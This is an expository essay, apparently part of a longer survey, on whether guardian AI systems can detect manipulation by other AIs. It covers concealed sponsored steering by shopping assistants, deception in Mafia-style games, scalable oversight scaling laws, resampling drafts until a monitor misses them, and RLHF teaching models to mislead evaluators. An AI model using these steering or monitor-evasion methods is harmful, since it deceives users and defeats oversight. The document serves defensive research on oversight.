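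Irving and colleagues use the choice of a holiday to explain debate. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate can settle the choice because the traveller can compare the two places once the facts are clear. But a persuader can also change how a judge weighs the facts. If months of conversation have convinced a client that only timid people care about fees, the guardian can prove that the broker hid a fee and still lose the debate.

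## Detecting persuasion from the text of a conversation

A guardian can only argue against a broker once it has detected that something is wrong. If it has no table of fees and no access to the broker's activations, it has to detect this from the conversation alone. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models detect persuasion in short texts, and whether detection is harder when an AI wrote the text.

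### Overt and subtle persuasion

The researchers started with three collections of texts that people had written and annotators had labelled. One contained news articles in English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Russian. The second contained posts on X by diplomats and government authorities, and the third came from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users try to change one another's opinions. For each collection and language, the researchers took roughly 500 persuasive texts and 500 non-persuasive ones. Four language models then produced new versions of every persuasive text in four ways:

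- *Paraphrasing* kept the meaning and the level of persuasion.
- *Intensifying* made the persuasion stronger.
- *Subtle rewriting* kept the meaning but made the persuasion "more subtle and harder to detect".
- *Open-ended writing* started from a neutral one-sentence summary, which the model turned into a persuasive text.

The resulting benchmark, Persuaficial, contains about 65,000 AI-written texts. The same four models then served as detectors. They read one text at a time and answered yes or no to whether the text contained persuasion, and they were told to answer no when unsure.

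The researchers scored the detectors by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of persuasive texts a detector catches with the share of its "yes" answers that are correct. These are the scores on the English news articles, averaged over the four models that wrote the AI versions:

| Detector | Human-written | AI, open-ended | AI, intensified | AI, subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.740 | 0.896 | 0.815 | 0.403 |
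| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.746 | 0.874 | 0.811 | 0.458 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.757 | 0.856 | 0.821 | 0.645 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.755 | 0.812 | 0.795 | 0.652 |

Overt AI persuasion was easier to detect than human persuasion, and subtle AI persuasion was much harder. Across the three English collections, F1 was on average 9.75% higher for open-ended texts than for human ones, 5.33% higher for intensified texts and 20.42% lower for subtle texts. Paraphrasing made almost no difference. The drop for subtle texts in English ranged from 5% for Gemma on the Reddit arguments to 46% for GPT-4.1 Mini on the news, and in the other five languages from 9% to 43%.

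The same models rewrote the texts and served as detectors, so the rewriters were no more capable than the detectors. A short instruction to be subtle was enough, even without feedback from the detectors. The subtle rewrites used "might" more often than the human originals and had a larger share of plain statements, while the intensified texts had more words like "best" and "faster".

### How many texts the detectors missed

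F1 mixes two kinds of error that matter differently to a guardian. But the researchers used the same 500 non-persuasive texts in every test of a given collection, so the published scores are enough to separate them. If a detector catches *c* of the 500 persuasive texts and wrongly flags *f* of the 500 non-persuasive ones, then

F1 = 2*c* / (500 + *c* + *f*)

GPT-4.1 Mini's scores on the English news fit *f* = 115. Catching all 500 open-ended texts then gives 1000/1115, or 0.897, and catching 361 of the human-written ones gives 722/976, or 0.740. Both agree with the scores that Modzelewski and colleagues published. The same calculation for all four detectors gives these rates:

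| Detector | Non-persuasive texts wrongly flagged | Human-written persuasion caught | Subtle AI persuasion caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 23% | 72% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 29% | 77% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 34% | 81% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46% | 89% | 71% |

GPT-4.1 Mini flagged subtle persuasion only slightly more often than it flagged texts with no persuasion. If 5% of the texts a guardian reads are persuasive, a flag from this detector raises the probability that a text is persuasive to about 14% for ordinary human persuasion, but only to about 7% for subtle persuasion. Gemini was better at telling subtle persuasion from none, flagging it 25 percentage points more often, but it also flagged nearly half of the harmless texts.

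On the Reddit arguments, the detectors flagged between 80% and 95% of the texts labelled non-persuasive as persuasive, and hardly more of the texts labelled persuasive. Because everybody on the forum is arguing, a "non-persuasive" text is probably still an argument, perhaps one that failed to change anyone's mind. The detectors responded to persuasive language, which doesn't show whether an argument succeeded.

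Detecting persuasion doesn't reveal whether an argument is fair either. Modzelewski and colleagues define persuasive text as text that uses language in a specific way to influence the reader, and list six broad approaches. Some are suspect, such as distraction and attacks on reputation. Others include "justification", which means supporting a statement with an explanation, and "call", which means encouraging the reader to act. An honest broker who writes, "Choose Anchor, because its average return is higher", uses both. A perfect detector of persuasion would therefore flag most good advice, and a guardian would still have to work out which flagged messages were manipulative.

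Detecting that an AI wrote a text is a different, easier problem. Simple classifiers using 196 measures of writing style separated GPT-4.1 Mini's open-ended texts from human ones with 97–98% accuracy, and its subtle rewrites with 84–87%. This could help a forum moderator, but a client talking to an AI broker already knows that an AI wrote the messages.

All four detectors are old by late 2026. A guardian could now use a much stronger one, but a persuader could use a stronger model too. Nobody measured whether the subtle texts persuaded anyone, which is a larger gap in the evidence. Annotators found that nearly all of a sample of 400 AI-written texts contained some persuasion, but softening a text may also make it less effective.

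### A shopping assistant with a sponsor

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, measured both how well hidden persuasion works and how many people notice it. In two experiments in January and February, 2,012 regular eBook readers in the United States each chose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, expecting to receive it. For each person, the researchers randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. About 400 people took part in each of five conditions:

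- *Search*: a conventional search page listed the sponsored books first.
- *Neutral chat*: an AI assistant showed the sponsored books first but described every book in the catalogue's words.
- *Persuasive chat*: the assistant had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books and never to mention the sponsorship.
- *Disclosed persuasion*: the assistant also tried to persuade, but participants read a warning that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
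- *Concealed persuasion*: the assistant had instructions to persuade so subtly that people wouldn't notice any bias.

Each assistant ran on one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235B and Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the assistant or search page had favoured.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Share of the books they named that were sponsored |
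|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Disclosed persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Persuasion roughly tripled that rate, and fewer than a quarter of the people exposed to it noticed any bias.

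The assistants that tried to hide their bias were about 20 points less effective than those that persuaded openly, but still 14 points more effective than the neutral assistant. With the concealing assistants, the share of people who noticed bias did not differ significantly from the share in the search and neutral conditions. The five models didn't differ reliably from one another.

These figures come from people who weren't looking for bias. The researchers asked about it only at the end, and had told participants not to search the web for more information about the books. A suspicious shopper, or a guardian whose only job is to look for steering, might do much better.

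Disclosure made people more likely to notice but didn't protect them much. With a warning and a label on every sponsored book, the share who chose one was 5.7 points lower, which could easily be due to chance. The true effect could be anything from a fall of about 15 points to a rise of about 4. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books were sponsored but not how the assistant's arguments favoured them. Some assistants presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality. So knowing the persuader's aim may not be enough to resist it, and a guardian often doesn't know the aim. A guardian that only tells the client "this adviser earns a commission" may help about as much as the label did.

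The researchers assigned sponsorship at random, so the sponsored books were on average no worse than the others, and the persuaded participants seemed about as happy with their choices as everyone else. When the researchers offered everyone a dollar in place of the book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. After the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasion condition. Persuasion would do more harm if the sponsored product were worse than the alternatives, as when a broker promotes an inferior fund.

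### Steering by uneven treatment

To find out how the assistants persuaded people, the researchers recorded which of 11 strategies appeared in each book's description. In the persuasive chats, effusive praise was 96 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for the others, and links to the reader's own tastes were 65 points more common. Demonstrably false praise was only 3 points more common, so a guardian that checked only for false statements would have missed nearly all of the steering.

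The two strategies that best predicted whether someone chose a sponsored book were both ways of describing its rivals. The assistants attached caveats or warnings to rivals 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored books, and gave rivals flat, minimal descriptions 42 points more often. Conversations in which every rival had a caveat and no sponsored book did were about 21 points more likely to end in a sponsored choice than conversations that applied caveats equally to both. The corresponding difference was about 19 points for flat descriptions and about 12 for links to the reader's tastes.

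These are associations, because the assistants chose their own strategies. A shopper who was already leaning towards the sponsored book may have prompted the assistant to say less about the others. Praise for sponsored books was so common that the analysis could hardly have detected its effect. Even so, the result makes sense because a shopper picks one book from several, so making the others look dull helps as much as making one look good.

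This kind of steering leaves little evidence in the text. In the following invented example, someone asks an assistant to recommend a fantasy novel about the sea, and a publisher has paid the assistant's owner to promote *The Salt Road*.

| Book | In the catalogue | What the assistant wrote |
|---|---|---|
| *The Salt Road* | 610 pages, rated 4.1, a merchant's voyage | "You said you love the sea, and this voyage is gripping from the first storm. The harbour scenes are a delight." |
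| *Glass Orchard* | 590 pages, rated 4.4, a pirate queen's last raid | "A well-liked fantasy. It's long, so it may take some patience." |
| *Tern Island* | 320 pages, rated 4.3, a shipwrecked crew | "A fantasy novel set on an island." |

No factual claim here is false, and any bookseller might have written any of these sentences. The fault is in the difference between the descriptions, which a detector misses if it reads them one at a time. Such a detector may flag the mild praise for *The Salt Road*, but it has no basis for flagging the line about *Tern Island*, which contains no persuasive language, even though that line may have done the most to turn a reader away from the book.

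A guardian that reads all three together can see this difference without a catalogue. In Salvi and colleagues' persuasive chats, descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than those of the other books, and still 29 words longer in the concealed condition. But an assistant that honestly thought *The Salt Road* suited this reader best would also describe it at length, mention the reader's love of the sea and say less about the rest, so the guardian can't tell from the chat alone whether the book deserves the extra attention.

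### What a guardian could check with the catalogue

With the catalogue, the guardian can test whether the assistant applied the same standards to every book. The assistant warned that *Glass Orchard* is long, but *The Salt Road* is 20 pages longer and came with no warning. It has the lowest rating of the three. *Tern Island* is about a shipwreck, which the assistant left out although the reader had asked for the sea. The guardian could write:

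"*The Salt Road* is longer than *Glass Orchard* and has the lowest rating here. *Tern Island* is about a shipwrecked crew."

The reader can confirm all of this in a few seconds. The guardian doesn't have to know about the sponsor or be as good at selling as the assistant. As in Wojtowicz's model, checking is easy for a guardian that has the missing facts. It looks up each caveat and selling point for every book, which takes 50 look-ups for five books and ten points.

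Checking caveats may be more useful than checking for flat descriptions. When Salvi and colleagues told the assistants to conceal their bias, the gap in flat descriptions shrank from 42 points to 8, but the gap in caveats fell only from 55 to 38. Writing a little more about the rivals was apparently easy for the assistants, but they still warned people about them.

The guardian could also ignore the descriptions and search the catalogue for the books that best match the reader's request. This would matter more in a real shop than in the experiment, where a search tool picked five books at a time and the assistants were instructed to show them all. A real assistant might be free to leave out the best rival, and a guardian that sees only the chat couldn't know that the book exists.

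Some things would remain uncertain even with the catalogue:

- Claims such as "critics consider this a landmark" were 43 points more common for sponsored books in the persuasive chats. The researchers put a claim in this category only if the catalogue could neither confirm nor refute it, so a guardian would need reviews or other sources.
- A warning that a book starts slowly may be fair, and page counts and ratings don't settle it.
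- A catalogue doesn't normally list who has paid for promotion.

A guardian might try to discover the sponsor by sending the same request to the assistant several times. This would have worked quite well in the experiment, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and the assistant's top recommendation would have changed for no apparent reason. It would work badly when a publisher pays to promote one title, because the assistant would recommend that title every time, just as an honest assistant would recommend the best match every time. Comparing the assistant's answers with those of an unsponsored assistant would be more informative.

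An auditor who has the list of sponsored books and many conversations can detect steering more easily. If sponsorship is random and one book in five is sponsored, the probability that an honest assistant favours the sponsored book in all of five conversations is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. A handful of conversations is therefore enough to easily detect steering that is almost invisible in any one of them. Real sponsors may promote books that are popular anyway, so an auditor would need to allow for that and examine more conversations.

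The coding of the strategies is the closest the study comes to testing a guardian with a catalogue. Salvi and colleagues gave three AI models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) the catalogue entry for each book and detailed definitions of the 11 strategies. They counted a strategy as present only if all three models agreed that it was. Two researchers had also coded 75 of the descriptions. Measured against what both researchers had marked, the models' combined labels had an F1 of 0.86 for caveats and 0.80 for flat descriptions.

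This is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that a weak guardian would succeed. Three of the five assistants ran on earlier models from the same companies as the coders, so the coders were probably at least as capable. The coders were also told which books were sponsored, although they were instructed to ignore it. They only had to recognize a caveat, not decide whether the book deserved it.

### How far people agree on the labels

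All of these scores compare a detector with human labels, and people don't always agree on the labels. The two researchers who coded the 75 descriptions gave the same answer on caveats 92% of the time, but on flat descriptions only 84% of the time. Given how often each said yes, they would have agreed on flat descriptions about 52% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance. For flat descriptions it was (84 − 52)/(100 − 52), or 0.67, and for caveats it was 0.82.

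If one researcher's labels were the answer key, the other would score 84% on flat descriptions. A detector with the same score might be as good as an expert or better, and the test couldn't show which, because it would count the detector as mistaken wherever the detector was right and the answer key was wrong. Labels for flat descriptions are also relatively easy to produce, since the researchers had a written definition and the original catalogue text and didn't have to decide whether anyone was being manipulated.

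Annotators who label datasets of manipulative dialogue have to make that harder judgement. An early dataset, *MentalManip* (2024), contains 4,000 dialogues from film scripts. Models have had great difficulty naming the techniques in it, even though manipulation between film characters tends to be more dramatic than a shopping assistant's and should be easier to see. *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) reports results on the *MentalManip* test set for denial, evasion, feigned innocence and rationalization. F1 never rose above 0.16 with any of four ways of prompting. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the model found about 10% of the cases of denial, and only 23% of the cases it labelled as denial were correct. Debatable labels may partly explain these low scores, since a character who evades a question may also be denying something.

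Later datasets use more natural speech. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) introduced ReaMent, with 5,000 dialogues from web videos. The paper also provides a smaller set of only the dialogues on which all the annotators agreed. This set has cleaner labels, but testing a detector only on it leaves out the cases that people found difficult, which are probably the ones a skilled persuader would use.

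The same work defines mental manipulation as using language to influence or control someone's state of mind or perception "for the manipulator's benefit". Someone who watches a whole film usually finds out who benefits, but an annotator who reads only one scene may have to guess. An annotator reading the three descriptions of fantasy novels would also have to guess. The descriptions may well be manipulative by this definition, but nothing in them shows that anyone is paying to promote *The Salt Road*.

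People can agree almost perfectly on narrower questions. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), two raters checked how six companion apps replied to users saying goodbye. They looked for six manipulative tactics, such as suggesting that the user was leaving too soon or pressing them to respond. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.91 and 1.00 for each app. The raters found manipulation in 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps and in none from the sixth.

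High agreement doesn't prove that the raters were right, because two people can make the same mistake. But unlike most annotators, they knew what the user wanted, because the user had just said they wanted to leave. A reply that tried to keep the user there plainly worked against that. When a user asks an assistant for "something good to read", a guardian has far less to compare the answer with.

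## Deception and detection by the same models in games

In the game Mafia, also known as Werewolf, one or more players secretly belong to the mafia. At night they kill another player, and by day the survivors discuss who did it and vote to remove a suspect. The villagers win if they vote out the whole mafia, and the mafia wins once it is no longer outnumbered. Because the game assigns the roles, researchers know who was deceiving whom, whereas annotators may disagree about whether a shopping assistant manipulated a customer. Researchers can also have the same language model play a mafioso in one game and a villager in the next, which lets them directly compare how well it deceives and how well it detects deception.

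In 2023, Aidan O'Gara had OpenAI's GPT models play *Hoodwinked*, a text game about a killer in a house. According to the survey *AI Deception* (2023), larger models killed more often and were more likely to persuade the other players not to banish them. Researchers have since asked whether detection improves as fast as deception.

### Rating the two roles separately

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, gave each model one rating as a deceiver and another as a detector. In their version of Mafia, one model played all five villagers and another played the single mafioso. They tried every pairing and fitted the ratings to the results with the Elo formula, which comes from chess. If *H* is the deceiver's rating and *G* is the detector's, then

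P(detector wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

When the ratings are equal, each side wins half the games. A detector facing a deceiver rated 400 points higher wins 1/(1 + 10) of the games, or 9.1%.

These ratings measure skill at one game. For general capability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. A gap in general capability may not carry over fully into a game. If only half of a 400-point general gap carries over, the deceiver is 200 points ahead in the game, and the detector wins 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or 24.0%, of the time.

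In Mafia, deception and detection ratings both rose roughly linearly with general capability, and detection rose faster. In debate, where the judge is the detector, the judge's rating rose while the debaters' ratings stayed level. Engels and colleagues had expected the debaters' result, since debaters argue against each other. They found a similar pattern on three of the four question sets they tried, but on the fourth, more capable judges did hardly any better.

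The slopes of these lines determine whether a fixed capability gap becomes more or less dangerous as AI improves. Suppose that each extra point of general rating adds 0.8 points to a model's detection rating and 0.5 to its deception rating, and that a model with a general rating of 1,200 is equally good at both. A detector with a general rating of 1,200 is then 200 points behind a 1,600-rated deceiver in the game and wins 24.0% of the time. If both models improve by 400 general points, the detector gains 320 points in the game and the deceiver gains 200. The gap shrinks to 80 points, and the detector wins 38.7% of the time. If the slopes were swapped, the detector's win rate would fall from 13.7% to 7.4%.

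The lines may also level off. Engels and colleagues showed this with a game where two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a total and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who can bring the total to 1, 6, 11, 16 and then 21 can't lose. Once a model has worked this out, being more capable doesn't help it or its opponent. More capability may similarly stop helping a guardian that checks average returns against a payoff table.

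### What the projected success rates mean

Engels and colleagues also used the ratings to project how well people could control AI systems much stronger than the ones they trust. At a general gap of 400 points, the estimated success rates for their four games were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for a game about hiding flaws in computer code, and 9.4% for a game about escaping from a fictional company.

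These rates are for oversight in several steps. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, until the chain reaches the target. Every check has to succeed, so the overall rate is the product of the rates for the individual steps.

Whether extra checks help depends on the game. Suppose that detectors have a 300-point advantage over deceivers of the same general capability, and that each additional point of general capability adds one point in the game. A single check across a 400-point capability gap leaves the detector 100 points behind, with a 36.0% chance of success. If two checks split the gap equally, the detector is 100 points ahead in each and wins each with a probability of 64.0%, so both succeed 41.0% of the time. With three checks, the chance that all succeed falls to 37.8%. Without the initial advantage, a single check would succeed 9.1%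 of the time, and two checks would both succeed 5.8% of the time (0.240²).

A user's guardian normally makes one check, with no chain of intermediate models. The published rates are for the best number of steps between 1 and 20, so on the same fitted lines a single check would do no better than 13.5% in Mafia. The 51.7% rate for debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing.

The Mafia figure is hard to take literally. If the villagers drew lots to decide whom to remove, they would catch the mafioso in 37.5% of games that start with a day and 46.7% of games that start with a night. In a game that starts with a night, five players remain for the first draw, which finds the mafioso with probability 1/5. If it fails, the next night leaves three players and the second draw succeeds with probability 1/3, for a total of 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3, or 46.7%. Engels and colleagues write that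 random players almost never win the games other than debate, which doesn't seem right for Mafia.

A very persuasive mafioso could perhaps talk the villagers into choosing worse than they would at random. But the projection may also be wrong this far outside the tested range. The tested models, all from early 2025 or before, spanned only 274 points, and the formula doesn't account for the fact that a village can always ignore the discussion. The finding that detection rose faster within the tested range is better supported than any of the 400-point estimates.

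### Whether stronger models gain more at deceiving

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, reached the opposite conclusion, that progress at the frontier improves deception more than detection. They had 18 models play 2,054 games of a text version of Among Us, in which five crewmates do tasks on a ship while two impostors try to kill them without being caught. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher ratings as impostors than other models. As crewmates, however, smaller and older kinds of models were about as good as the frontier models.

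However, the crewmate rating measures more than detection, because crewmates can also win by finishing all their tasks. A model that completes tasks quickly can earn a good rating even if it accepts every alibi. Impostors also win if time runs out.

Team size can also distort the comparison between roles. The researchers filled each game's five crewmate places and two impostor places with randomly chosen models. Suppose a team is as strong as the average of its members, and one model is 400 points better than all the others in both roles. As a crewmate, it raises its team's average by 80 points, which gives the team a 61.3% chance of winning. As an impostor, it raises its team's average by 200 points, which gives a 76.0% chance. Its ratings would therefore settle about 80 points above average as a crewmate and about 200 as an impostor, although it is equally good at both.

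When comparing the two ratings, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso treated a point of one as equal to a point of the other. The model in this example would appear to be a much better deceiver than detector. Team size alone could therefore produce the pattern they found, though this doesn't show that their conclusion is false. They also ran 400 games between two models, Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Phi-4. Llama did better as the impostor and Phi-4 as the crewmate. That fits their conclusion, but it is only one pair of models, and crewmates could win these games by finishing tasks too.

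*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) removes most of these complications by using Mini-Mafia, a game with one mafioso, one detective and two villagers. On the only night, the mafioso kills a villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then send two rounds of messages and vote. The mafioso and the detective usually accuse each other, and the remaining villager must decide which to believe. A villager who guesses at random is right half the time.

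Grok 3 Mini, a small and cheap model, was the best detector of the ten models, with an accuracy of 85.7%. Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model overall, was the worst at 50.6%. In one game, the detective immediately reported that her investigation had identified the mafioso. Claude Sonnet 4 said it was leaning towards believing her, then voted to arrest her.

The researchers also published the number of wins for each model in each role, against the same five pairs of other players. Averaging these over 500 games per role gives slightly different figures from the accuracies, but the same best and worst detectors:

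| Model | Won as mafioso | Won as villager | Won as detective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Mini | 35% | 84% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 72% | 72% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40% | 71% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 33% | 63% | 63% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25% | 59% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28% | 58% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 58% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 56% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 56% | 50% |
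| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 54% | 71% |

Compared with the three small open models (Qwen, Llama and Mistral), the three full-size ones (Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek) won about 15 percentage points more often as mafiosos but only 9 points more often as villagers. This difference appears to support Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, but it depends largely on Claude Sonnet 4. Without that model, the gains are 16 points as mafiosos and 15 as villagers, so the comparison can't establish a general trend.

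The rankings also depend on the instructions. When Costa and Vicente replaced their prompt of about 800 words with a 12-word one, the models' new scores as mafiosos correlated with the original scores at only about 0.5. Still, Grok 3 Mini's result shows that a model's general capability can be a poor guide to how well it detects lies. Someone choosing a guardian would do better to test candidates on the task than to pick the one with the highest general rating.

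### Votes, numbers and evidence

Differences in the rules explain part of the disagreement between these studies. In Engels and colleagues' Mafia, making the detector more capable improves five players at once, and voting can magnify the improvement. A client with one guardian doesn't get this benefit. If five people each have a 60% chance of picking the right one of two suspects, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. Raising each person's chance to 70% raises the majority's to 83.7%, a gain of about 15 points instead of 10. Five copies of one model will often make the same mistake, so the real gain is probably smaller.

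Voting rules can also help the deceivers. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) ran 100 games with two werewolves and six other players, and removed a suspect only if a majority agreed. The werewolves won 70 games, the villagers won 10, and 20 had no declared winner. If the villagers are mildly suspicious of several players, nobody is removed and the werewolves can kill again that night.

After each statement in these games, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged it. Agarwal and colleagues report that 72% of the statements players flagged were deceptive, and that players flagged 48% of the deceptive statements. Speakers marked 69% of all statements as deceptive, so someone who flagged statements at random would have been right 69% of the time. The published counts don't quite match the reported percentages, but they also show weak detection,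 with players flagging 57% of the deceptive statements and 44% of the honest ones.

The labels in *WOLF* are doubtful. Villagers marked 71% of their own statements as deceptive, almost as many as the werewolves (76%), apparently because they counted caution and hedging as deception. The abstract gives a much lower figure for the werewolves, 31% of turns, and the paper doesn't name the model that played. In other games, honest players seldom lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues had to instruct models to produce examples of crewmates lying in Among Us so that they could test their probes. The detection rates in *WOLF* are therefore weak evidence about how well models recognize lies.

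Its record of suspicion over time is more informative because it uses the players' assigned roles. Average suspicion of the werewolves rose from about 52% in the early rounds to 62% by the end, while suspicion of the villagers stayed around 45%. More rounds gave the players more votes, deaths and contradictions to compare. Honest players who withheld information also attracted suspicion. Suspicion of the seer, who can inspect a player's role each night, averaged 57% before the seer revealed what they knew and 49% afterwards.

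The kind of evidence also varies between games. In Among Us, a crewmate may see an impostor next to a body. In ordinary Mafia, players get some evidence from votes and deaths, but the villager in Mini-Mafia has only the statements of two players. A guardian that reads a broker's messages without access to records is closest to the Mini-Mafia villager.

### When nobody knows that there is a liar

Even the Mini-Mafia villager has a large advantage over such a guardian, because the villager knows that exactly one of the other two players is the mafioso. A guardian doesn't know whether the broker is deceiving anyone. Suppose Grok 3 Mini's accuracy carried over unchanged, and it flagged 85.7% of deceptive brokers and 14.3% of honest ones. If 5% of brokers were deceptive, only 24% of its warnings would be correct.

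Villagers also know what the mafia wants, and a mafioso who claims to be innocent must lie. A broker can steer a client with true statements and may have an aim that the guardian has never considered. Deceivers in games often avoid plain lies too. *Lies We Can See* (2026), a study of deception in a three-dimensional version of Among Us, reports that Milkowski and Weninger (2026) found that language models playing the game mostly deceived by equivocating.

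*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in a game without an assigned liar. Four players choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to a player who doesn't share it, and the fourth is a "death room" that costs a point. One player knows which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone does. The informed player could warn everyone and still arrange to have a food room to itself.

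The informed player behaved deceptively in 73% of games. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. The definition of deception is broad enough to include saying nothing while another player heads for the death room, which is mostly what Grok did. But Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another player in 90% of its games. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were not consistently more honest.

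When the researchers told all the players that one of them knew the location, deception collapsed in six of the eight models. This suggests that when players expect a liar, it can change the potential liar's behavior as well as how carefully everyone else listens. The result is encouraging for a guardian if the broker knows it is there. However, the players in this experiment chose whether to deceive, and a broker instructed to sell a particular fund might be harder to deter.

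*Four Bridges* also reports that players often challenged an honest warning about the death room or asked for justification. Those who did entered the room twice as often as those who didn't. Their doubts were reasonable, since a player might invent a danger to keep a food room to itself.

Games leave out one of a guardian's main advantages, which is that it can look things up. A guardian that finds the broker's fee in a public record is more like the Mini-Mafia detective, who knows the truth and has to get someone else to believe it. Costa and Vicente found that a simple formula predicts the outcome quite well. If *p* is the mafioso's chance of winning, then

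ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

Here *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at revealing the truth, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. If the detective's skill is one point higher than the mafioso's, the mafioso wins 27% of the time with a typical villager (*v* = 1) and 5% of the time with a very perceptive one (*v* = 3). With a villager who can't tell the two apart (*v* = 0), the mafioso wins 50% of the time, however skilled the detective is.

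The best detective, GPT-5 Mini, revealed what it knew in the first round of 99.8% of its games. It won 95% of the time when Grok 3 Mini played both of the other roles, but only 59% when Mistral 7B did. In 70% of its games, Llama 3.1 8B never revealed that it was the detective, so its knowledge was mostly wasted. Detectives won about 7 percentage points more often when they spoke last. The detective has no evidence that the villager could check, unlike a guardian that has found a fee.

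## What happens when the persuader is trained against its checker

The models in these games had not been trained against the opponents they faced. A company that profits from a persuader can train it against the guardians its clients use until its messages get past them. The model in the theorem on filters doesn't need this training, but an ordinary persuader can gain a lot from it.

### Testing drafts against a guardian

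Suppose a guardian catches 99% of the manipulative messages in a test set, and a broker has a copy of the guardian. The broker can test manipulative drafts on the copy until one passes. If each draft independently has a 1% chance of passing, the broker needs 100 drafts on average, with a 50% chance of success within 69 drafts and a 99% chance within 459. The broker sends the client only the draft that passed, so the guardian catches none of the manipulative messages the client receives.

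If the guardian's miss rate falls tenfold, the broker needs only ten times as many drafts. At a miss rate of 0.1%, it needs about 1,000, which is still little work for a language model. The draft also has to persuade the client, and if only one passing draft in five would do so, the broker needs five times as many. Without a copy of the guardian, the broker would have to test its drafts on real clients. At a miss rate of 1%, it would set off about 99 warnings for every message that got through, and clients or a regulator might well notice.

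It also matters whether the guardian's misses have a common cause. If they are random, the broker has to search again for every message. But if the guardian never flags unfair caveats about rival funds, for example, the broker can discover this once and use it in every later conversation.

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) measured this difference with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat outputs that earned a reward. Models were trained to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know", and a grader decided which answers to reward. One artificial grader accepted 35% of all possible wrong answers, with no pattern to which ones. After training, it accepted 83–85% of its model's wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35–36% of its wrong answers to new questions. The model had memorised which wrong answers were rewarded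 for each training question. But when a grader favoured long answers, the model gave long answers to new questions too, in all eight runs.

In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a small verifier model that checks mathematical answers did well on a fixed test. The researchers then used it to train another model. After about 450 rounds of training, the verifier was rewarding answers far more generously than GPT-4o judged them, and the other model's accuracy later collapsed. An untrained verifier and a rule-based one did not fail in this way.

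### Training on human approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that people can be the weak checker. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers collect people's ratings of a model's outputs, train a reward model to predict those ratings, and then train the language model to earn high predicted ratings. The models in this study had about 7 billion parameters and are now very old.

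In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct decisions.

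| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passage questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a fall of 1.8 points for the case in the first row. In the second, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than chance. Less effort doesn't explain the rise, since the evaluators used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the programs after it.

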